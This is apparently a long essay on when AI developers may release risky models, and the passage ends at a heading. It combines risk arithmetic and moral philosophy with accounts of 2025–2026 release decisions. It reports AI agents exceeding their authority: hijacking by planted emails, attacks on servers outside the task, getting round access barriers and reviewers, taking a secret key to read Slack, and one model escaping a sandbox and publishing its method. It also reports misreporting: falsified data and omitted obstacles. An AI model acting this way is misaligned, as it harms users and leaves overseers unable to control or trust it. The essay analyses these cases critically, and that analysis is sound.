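Whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk depends on how the disaster would happen. Suppose there are five developers, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster by accident, for example by losing control of a model during training. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one developer withdraws, it is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

The withdrawal lowers the total risk by about 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly all of that developer's own 2%. The danger from the other four developers hardly reduces the benefit of having one fewer, so premise 4 is false for accidents of this kind.

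Now suppose an attacker wants help with a weapon, and any one of the five models could provide it. If one developer withdraws, the attacker uses another model, so the risk hardly changes. The argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents.

Even for misuse, this argument depends on how good the safeguards are. An attacker might try every model in turn, with the same independent chance of getting past each developer's safeguards.

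| Chance of getting past one developer's safeguards | Attacker succeeds with five models | Attacker succeeds with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.999% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 97% | 94% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% |

Withdrawing one model barely changes the attacker's chances when safeguards are poor, but cuts them by seven percentage points when safeguards are good. So the argument is strongest in an industry where everyone's safeguards are bad, and it gets weaker as they improve. By the same arithmetic, strengthening the safeguards on one model makes almost no difference if the other four are easy to misuse, yet few people would accept that as a reason not to strengthen them.

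Accident risk, like misuse risk, can move to other developers along with the users. An agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection does harm in proportion to how much people use it. If one developer withdraws and its users spread evenly over the other four, each of those has 25% more use. If that raises each one's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the withdrawal leaves the total risk at 9.6%. A developer can fairly use premise 4 for such a failure if its rivals' agents are equally easy to hijack and its users would switch to them.

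Anthropic makes the bolder claim that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe. In the five-developer example, the pause would have to raise each remaining developer's risk from 2% to more than about 2.5%. If the developer that pauses has a risk of only 1%, the others' risk would have to rise to more than about 2.25%. This could happen if the careful developer's research and example were keeping the others' risk down, but nobody has measured the size of that effect. Anthropic's rules for marginal risk analysis also treat misuse and loss of control alike, although the argument needs much more evidence when the risk is loss of control.

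### "Everyone else is reckless"

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, object that any developer can excuse itself by calling everyone else reckless. All five developers in the example could sincerely believe that they are the most careful, but at most one would be right, and the others would be staying in the race because they misjudged themselves. People are also poor judges of their own caution when they have a financial stake in the result.

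The industry's history gives this objection some force. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and several people later left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and helped found Anthropic. Each group may have been right about the company it was worried about, but each also added another competitor.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who counts only the results will tell George to accept. Williams thought that this overlooks George's particular responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what the other man does.

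Even someone who thinks George should accept the job may doubt that his case supports AI developers. George takes a job that would otherwise go to the enthusiast, so the laboratory still has the same number of chemists, whereas a new AI company adds a developer without replacing one. In the example, a sixth developer with a risk of only 1% would raise the total risk from 9.6% to 10.5%, unless its presence made the other five safer.

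### Acts that seem to make no difference

Another objection is that even if one developer's release changes nothing, that doesn't make it permissible. In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's bowl. The next week the bandits return, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no single bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover thought it absurd to consider the second raid any less wrong. On his view, each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm.

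Häggström's arithmetic is a good answer to a developer that calls its contribution to the risk negligible. By that arithmetic, a release that adds even 0.01 percentage points to the chance of killing everyone means 800,000 expected deaths.

Glover's bandits each take something, however small, but in the misuse example a release may add nothing, because the attacker already has four other models. Derek Parfit dealt with this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have done anything wrong, which can't be right. Parfit concluded that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

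If all five developers had withheld their models, the attacker would have had no model to use. So none of them can escape responsibility on the grounds that the other four released theirs too.

Parfit's principle is less helpful to a developer that is deciding what to do next and is sure that the other four won't stop. Withdrawing would keep it from taking part in the harm but would save nobody. It would still have a strong reason to seek an agreement under which all five stop, and to avoid making such an agreement less likely. The principle also doesn't refute Anthropic's stronger claim that staying in the race reduces the total risk. If that claim is true, leaving could do more harm than staying, but nobody has the evidence to show whether it is.

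### A prediction that can fulfil itself

Premise 4 is a prediction that other developers will go ahead, and those developers are making the same prediction. Each of the five developers might be willing to stop if the others did. But if each expects the others to continue, all five will continue and their predictions will come true.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for limiting the pace of AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), relays an Axios report that describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but each loses by slowing down alone. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (translated).

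Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a careful company can change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He also concedes that this method works best for the leading company, and that taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

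Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to set a good example, so its rivals copy the racing as well as the example. He doesn't think the example is worth the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can still set an example from second place, which would make staying in front harder to justify.

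Anthropic's influence on its rivals also makes it hard to treat the risks they create as unavoidable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. If rivals follow Anthropic in making promises, they may also follow it in dropping them, which Williams and Freund fear will happen, particularly with promises to pause.

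### The case for Anthropic's change

On the day version 3.0 came out, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", and replied that it never had been. The company could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund report that he still considered the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. He also thought sufficient regulation did not look likely.

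His reply is accurate about the wording, but Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund make this criticism and note that some people now trust the company's other commitments less.

Williams and Freund have mixed views of the change, which they give as individuals because GovAI takes no position. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it might have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and later used the exception, it would have been tempted to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken.

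That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't show that releasing a dangerous model would be justified. Williams and Freund accept that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report that calls the risk too high and then defends the release is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic must, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for governments and companies to limit the pace of AI together, and in November he proposed legislation.

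### Pauses in 2026

The prediction that no developer can realistically stop alone was tested in practice in the second half of 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The company later disclosed a September pause in both the training and evaluation of its most capable models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI said this hurt its competitive position.

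On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its tools for catching misuse were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay gives researchers six more weeks, and that Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. 凤凰网 instead describes the six weeks as a postponement of the first stage of training for a new model. In either case, Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

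Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, so it doesn't seem to have frightened investors. One day's share price is weak evidence of the long-term cost, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if a company can wait six weeks for better safeguards, competition from rivals doesn't justify releasing without any wait.

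A pause of weeks also sets a developer back much less than a permanent withdrawal, so these cases don't refute Anthropic's fear of falling behind. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks democracies have enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz reports with approval. OpenAI responded within hours of Amodei's announcement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind careless ones, but did not specify who would enforce the standards.

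## Releases with failures the developer had acknowledged

Without enforced shared standards, each developer decides for itself which known failures are acceptable. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released browser agents that attackers can hijack, and OpenAI has released a model that can break into well-protected computer systems. OpenAI has also withheld a model, and Anthropic has restricted who could use one. The companies described most of these failures in writing when they made their decisions, so outsiders can check which of the five premises the companies relied on and how well their safeguards worked.

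### Browser agents and prompt injection

In August 2025, Anthropic offered 1,000 paying customers a trial of Claude for Chrome (later Claude in Chrome), an agent that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms inside the user's browser. Before the trial, Anthropic ran 123 test attacks, and 23.6% of them succeeded without special safeguards. In one, the agent read an email containing a false claim that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and it deleted them without asking the user. Anthropic then added safeguards, such as asking the user before a purchase and blocking financial websites, which cut the rate to 11.2%.

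About one attack in nine still worked when Anthropic went ahead, relying mainly on premise 3. It argued that internal tests couldn't reproduce the sites people visit, the things they ask for or the attacks they meet. That is a reasonable case for what Anthropic did at that point, a trial with 1,000 users who knew about the problem, but it would have been a poor case for giving the agent to everyone.

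In November 2025, Anthropic extended access to more subscribers and reported an attack success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards. This test differed from the earlier one and used an attacker that could adapt, so the drop from 11.2% to 1% only roughly indicates the improvement. Anthropic wrote that even 1% is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, and the next day its head of security called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In December the company said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In one of OpenAI's own test attacks, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

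The comparison with scams supports premise 1, since people sensibly keep using email even though scammers use it. But a single planted text can hijack many agents, whereas a scammer has to fool each victim separately.

Small chances add up over many attacks, just as they do over many releases. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

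1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table gives the same calculation for two OpenAI models, using results from the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, safeguards and known risks at release.

| Chance that one attack succeeds | At least one success in 10 attacks | In 100 attacks | In 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
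| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Attempts in a real attack aren't independent. A page that has failed to hijack an agent 50 times will probably fail again, so 63% is too high for an attacker who keeps repeating one text. But it understates the danger from an attacker who tries 100 different texts, finds one that works, and reuses it on thousands of people.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in the company's automated test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold fall in the failure rate. At the new rate, the agents in the hotel example, which meet 100 planted pages a day, would be hijacked about once every five days, even without an approval step.

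Astra did less well in a second test, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, or send money. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, these figures would imply about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a three- to fourfold improvement. One likely reason Astra did better in the internal test is that OpenAI trained it to resist GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and then used GPT-Red's attacks in that test. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held earlier in the year, so an attacker who studied Astra might do better than 8.5%.

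None of these percentages gives the number of people whose agents someone actually hijacks, which also depends on exposure and on the other safeguards.

The rapid improvement shows that an agent released now is much safer than one released a year earlier. But it also weakens the argument, because premise 2 compares releasing now with waiting, and the faster the failure rate falls, the more users would gain by waiting for the next version. OpenAI attributes much of the progress to training against an automated attacker, which doesn't require public use. This weakens the possible reply that the failure rate falls because people use the agents.

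### GPT-6 Astra and the "sufficiently minimize" standard

Astra's ability to attack computer systems worried OpenAI more than its weakness to planted text. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold in either of two ways:

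- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a goal.

In one test, Astra built an attack that escaped from a protected browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still gave Astra the higher rating, which required stronger safeguards.

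OpenAI identified two ways such a model could cause severe harm. A criminal could use it to attack a target such as a power network or a bank, or the model could attack someone without authorization while pursuing an ordinary task. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release to work on both risks. It released Astra on 3 September because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

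The main figure for misuse comes from a test using jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI points out that its attackers wrote these requests to defeat earlier models, so the older model was bound to score low. Half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes the result more convincing. The test also left out the separate filters that check requests and answers, so fewer than 8.5% should get through in ordinary use.

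OpenAI also reduced the risk by limiting what most users can do. Developers of security software sometimes need to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with the access given to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had planned to give this access to a small group of testers first and then widen it.

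Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to protect themselves. The safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. A developer that counts defenders' gains as a benefit of release should subtract the gains its safeguards prevent.

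The second danger is that a model exceeds its authority. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests of this. Most were deliberately difficult and left out the safeguards the model has in ordinary use.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted server outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
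| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted result in simulated office work, with the usual rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took an action that a user would strongly object to, in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row covers 54,218 tasks based on real work by OpenAI's staff, in which the company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions as serious. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications arrived twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running program and used it to read the company's Slack messages. If outside users' tasks were similar, a million of them would produce about 630 such actions. OpenAI warns against using the result as a direct measure of risk outside the company, and the monitor may have flagged some harmless actions or missed harmful ones. Even if the rate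 of incidents halved, the total would still rise if use more than doubled.

OpenAI also admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### What the Astra figures leave open

Most of this evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra can do more damage when its safeguards fail. On the jailbreak test, the share of requests that got through fell by a factor of 4.8, from 41% to 8.5%. If attackers make as many attempts as before, the risk from misuse falls only if the average harm per success grows by a factor of less than 4.8. OpenAI gave Astra a higher danger rating because a success could do much more harm, but nobody knows how much more. The refusal figures therefore can't show on their own that the risk went down. The limits on access help more, since they reduce what an attacker gets from a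 successful request.

OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date, which can be true of a model that is also its most dangerous. Anthropic had explained this point five months earlier with a comparison to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

Some outside tests produced less reassuring results than OpenAI's own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked systems outside its task, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its environment might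 be fake, so it may behave differently when it believes the targets are real. Still, a company relying only on the planted-server test, where Astra never attacked, could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo was not very reassured by low rates like this, because it had little time and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

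The biological safeguards show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, found that the model with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two tests used different questions and probably different definitions of danger, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure is wrong, but it shows how much the result depends on who decides which requests are dangerous.

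OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor for unauthorized actions runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests that arrive through other companies' software, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically. OpenAI also thinks some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them hard to find. Its own search before release found new ones, which it then tried to block. Four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

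OpenAI used nearly the whole argument to defend the release. Its view that no model is free of jailbreaks is premise 1, and Astra's help to defenders is the benefit in premise 2. It is widening access in stages and keeps a team ready to respond to new attacks, as premise 3 requires. It also wrote that defenders need to work faster because advanced cyber abilities are spreading, which is a mild version of premise 4. On premise 5, it explained only who made the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

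To minimize a risk normally means to make it as small as possible, but "sufficiently minimize" allows a larger risk, and OpenAI published no figure for how large. Under the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable", OpenAI would have to explain why a further measure, such as another month of outside testing, was grossly out of proportion to the danger. OpenAI's published case describes the safeguards it added but gives no such explanation.

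### GPT-6.1 Astra fails the test

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI withheld the next version. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that people had expected the model in October, but internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and how it handled its authority to act. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

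The company was concerned that the model might go beyond its assigned task and might not accurately tell the user what it had done. These two faults make each other worse. A user has a chance to undo the damage if an agent reports that it exceeded its authority, but otherwise may not know there is anything to undo.

Customers want an agent to be persistent, because one that stops at the first error message is safe but not very useful. Persistence also caused the problems with OpenAI's long-running research model that summer. OpenAI therefore had to give up a real benefit to avoid the harm, which makes this case a better test of its standard than a model with no benefits would have been.

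Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects scientists' responses. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to halt the rollout and found it odd that anyone would debate the decision. He argued that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car "knowing that its brakes sometimes fail", and he saw no reason to hold AI agents to a different standard.

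Taken literally, Baronchelli's comparison would rule out every car, because every make of brake fails occasionally. Regulators care about how often brakes fail and whether the maker can fix them. The comparison would also have ruled out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that same month and which tried to get round barriers in 19% of the runs of one test. But he has a good point that the developer has to justify the release. A carmaker that knew of a dangerous brake fault couldn't defend itself by pointing out how useful the car was. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had released too little information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

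Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, because such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, so the company needs evidence from other tests. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, was more skeptical of talk of slowing down and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

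OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when their companies were under pressure to show more responsibility. A decision that helps a company's reputation can still be correct, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without outside scrutiny.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, with tests of whether the model respects warnings, obeys an automated reviewer and avoids misleading its users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that it came with lower prices for outside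 developers and stricter cyber safeguards, which could hinder some security research.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the seven highlights of the new system card and comments on each. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well than before. It also strengthened its protection against people who copy a model by training another on its answers. The new Astra again reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it was the first model OpenAI had released to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns the ability to speed up AI research.

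GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "blocker deception", apparently about this problem.

This is awkward for OpenAI because inaccurate reporting was one of its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be a far better model. However, the highlights compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last version that passed, and don't mention any fix for the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI fixed the problem or decided that a smaller amount of it was acceptable.

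Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, so he thinks similar scores on the same tests mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible, especially since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. But the similar scores could also mean that the models' behavior stayed the same.

### Claude Mythos Preview

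Anthropic had already faced the problem of a model with dangerous cyber abilities. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser. It decided not to offer the model to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

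Mythos Preview also had an uncontrolled failure mode. In one test, researchers asked an early version to break out of a restricted computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic made its comparison with mountain guides when it described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment risk.

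Unlike in an ordinary launch, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving the model to the people who could do most to reduce the harm. Most of the benefit it claimed was repaired software, which didn't require public access. Anthropic could also delay a public release because nobody else had yet announced a comparable model. The lack of a rival made premise 4 hard to use, although Anthropic expected others to catch up before long and cited this as a reason to start the repairs quickly.

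The restriction was only partial. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum Group, describes the Mythos models as the basis of Claude Fable 5.1, with the full cyber ability still confined to Glasswing. Google likewise gives only approved defenders access to a version of Gemini with fewer restrictions on security work. All three developers have therefore reached much the same compromise, releasing a model to the public with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Jailbreaks matter to all three because they can get past those blocks.

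Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to hold Mythos Preview back. Anthropic's most cautious release decision up to then was therefore voluntary. This is to its credit, but it also means the policy would have allowed a general release.

Anthropic's risk reports rate overall risk in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as very low but not negligible. In April, it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview's possible misalignment as very low, but higher than for previous models. Both judgements may well be right. But if the risk can rise from one model to the next and still be rated "very low", readers can't tell how many more increases it would take for Anthropic to change the rating. Verbal ratings also can't be used in the inequality behind premise 2, because they can't be subtracted from the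 value of repairing thousands of flaws.

### Whether the standard binds

A standard binds a company if it sometimes stops a release the company would otherwise make. OpenAI's standard did this in September 2026, when the company gave up an expected launch because of a fault many customers might have tolerated. The company also lost something by delaying GPT-6 Astra and limiting its cyber abilities. These decisions are evidence against the cynical view that developers will always find a way to call a risk acceptable.

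The standard is much weaker as a promise to outsiders. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it sometimes exceeded its authority, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for doing so, and released GPT-6.2 Astra although it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI may have applied the same limit each time, if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than the other two, or it may have changed the limit. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, and a limit that OpenAI had set before seeing them, to tell which happened. At present OpenAI both sets the limit and judges whether a model is within it.

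The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

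The reporter's sources are anonymous, and people with worries are more likely to talk to her than people without them. But company leaders rely on these employees' tests and warnings when they decide that safeguards are sufficient. If many of these employees think the next models can't meet the standard, the companies will have to either hold those models back or overrule their staff.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose training was delayed to allow for more security. The spokesperson also objected to reserving the strongest models for internal use, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

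That objection is correct about loss of control. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but it doesn't protect outsiders from the model while the company's staff and agents keep using it. For a model that its developer can't contain, the decision about acceptable risk comes before release, when the company decides whether to train it and what to connect it to.

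## When it is permissible to impose a risk on other people

A developer that decides whether to train a model, or what to connect it to, is also deciding for strangers. According to premise 5, it may do so, but that premise could be false even if the other four are true. Starr found that people accept much greater risks when they choose them. This helps explain why people resent imposed risks, but it doesn't show when imposing a risk is wrong.

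*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains why neither of the two simplest rules works. The first treats exposing someone to any risk as a violation of that person's rights, which would forbid driving, because every car on the road slightly raises other people's chance of dying. The second allows a risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms, which can mean sacrificing one person for the rest. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only available repairman can stop it, but he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion afterwards. The manager could instead let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Under the second rule, the manager must send the repairman in, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, because sending him in would be unfair to him.

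### Adding up benefits and harms

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI system to ten million people. Each of them gets a benefit worth $50, perhaps a few hours saved on paperwork, and faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. The developer should expect ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. Suppose also that each person's risk counts as a $10 loss to them, which values each expected death at $10 million, a little less than US government agencies usually do.

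total benefit = 10,000,000 × $50 = $500 million

total harm = 10 × $10 million = $100 million

A utilitarian judges an act by its total effect on everyone's well-being, and so would permit the release unless some alternative would do better. Hansson accepts that this method has an advantage when a decision affects many people independently. If compulsory seat belts would lower a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year. The ten expected deaths in the example are similarly predictable. The method lacks this advantage when there is a small chance of one enormous disaster, such as a nuclear war, because no number of other good decisions could make up for it.

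His main objection is that the sum ignores who gains and who loses. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while the people living nearby bear the entire health risk and get only a small share of the money. Critics say that such a calculation disregards the separateness of persons, because it treats one person's gain as if it made up for another's loss. They want policies that can be justified to every person affected, as *So severe and close restraint*, an essay on public health emergencies, explains.

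### Rights and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates them. In the rights tradition he was defending, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size for a theft, it is hard to see why there should be a minimum probability for a risk, such as one in 100,000. Hansson agrees that any such limit would have to come from outside the theory.

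Nozick argued that, roughly, people may do many slightly risky things if they compensate anyone they harm. He thought a community may ban activities that are too dangerous, but must compensate people the ban disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy whom it forbids to drive. Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people have a right against risk in addition to their right not to be harmed. David McCarthy defended such a right and thought that someone who imposes a risk can owe compensation for the risk itself, whether or not harm follows.

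On McCarthy's approach, the release looks permissible, because each user's $50 benefit exceeds the $10 risk. If the developer owes compensation only for actual harm, it must pay for ten deaths, and money can't compensate a dead person. It may also be unable to identify the victims. Nearly 80,000 of ten million people would die in an ordinary year, so nobody would notice ten extra deaths unless they had an unusual cause.

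Hansson describes the same difficulty in identifying the victims of chemicals. If a substance gives five in every 1,000 people a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, doctors can identify each victim. If it raises the rate of leukaemia from 10 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000, they know that about a third of the patients are victims, but not which ones. If it raises the rate of lung cancer from 100 in 1,000 to 105 in 1,000, nobody can distinguish the increase from chance. Paying everyone for the risk avoids this problem, but $10 each would do little to console the ten families.

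BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) argues that nobody should impose a risk unless the total benefits exceed the costs, whoever receives them. Even then, whoever imposes the risk should also look for qualified volunteers or offer extra pay on fair terms, compensate people who are harmed as far as possible, and take special care to keep the risk low. This works well for nurses, whom an employer can ask and pay, but is harder to apply to ten million strangers.

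More recently, *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (Smith 2024) tries to defend the right against risk by changing what counts as a risk. Smith begins with the example of making toast, which has a tiny chance of harming someone else. If only probability matters, it is hard to explain why this is innocent when other small risks are not. Smith therefore distinguishes risk based on probability from risk based on what is normal. If a toaster burns down a neighbour's flat, there must be some explanation for what went wrong, whereas a loaded gun going off in a game of Russian roulette needs no special explanation.

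This distinction is of little help to a developer whose system has an uncontrolled failure mode. A browser agent obeying planted text is not an abnormal event, because the developer has already measured how often it happens. The hijack is therefore more like the gun case than the toaster case, even if the chance of it is small.

### Prospects or outcomes

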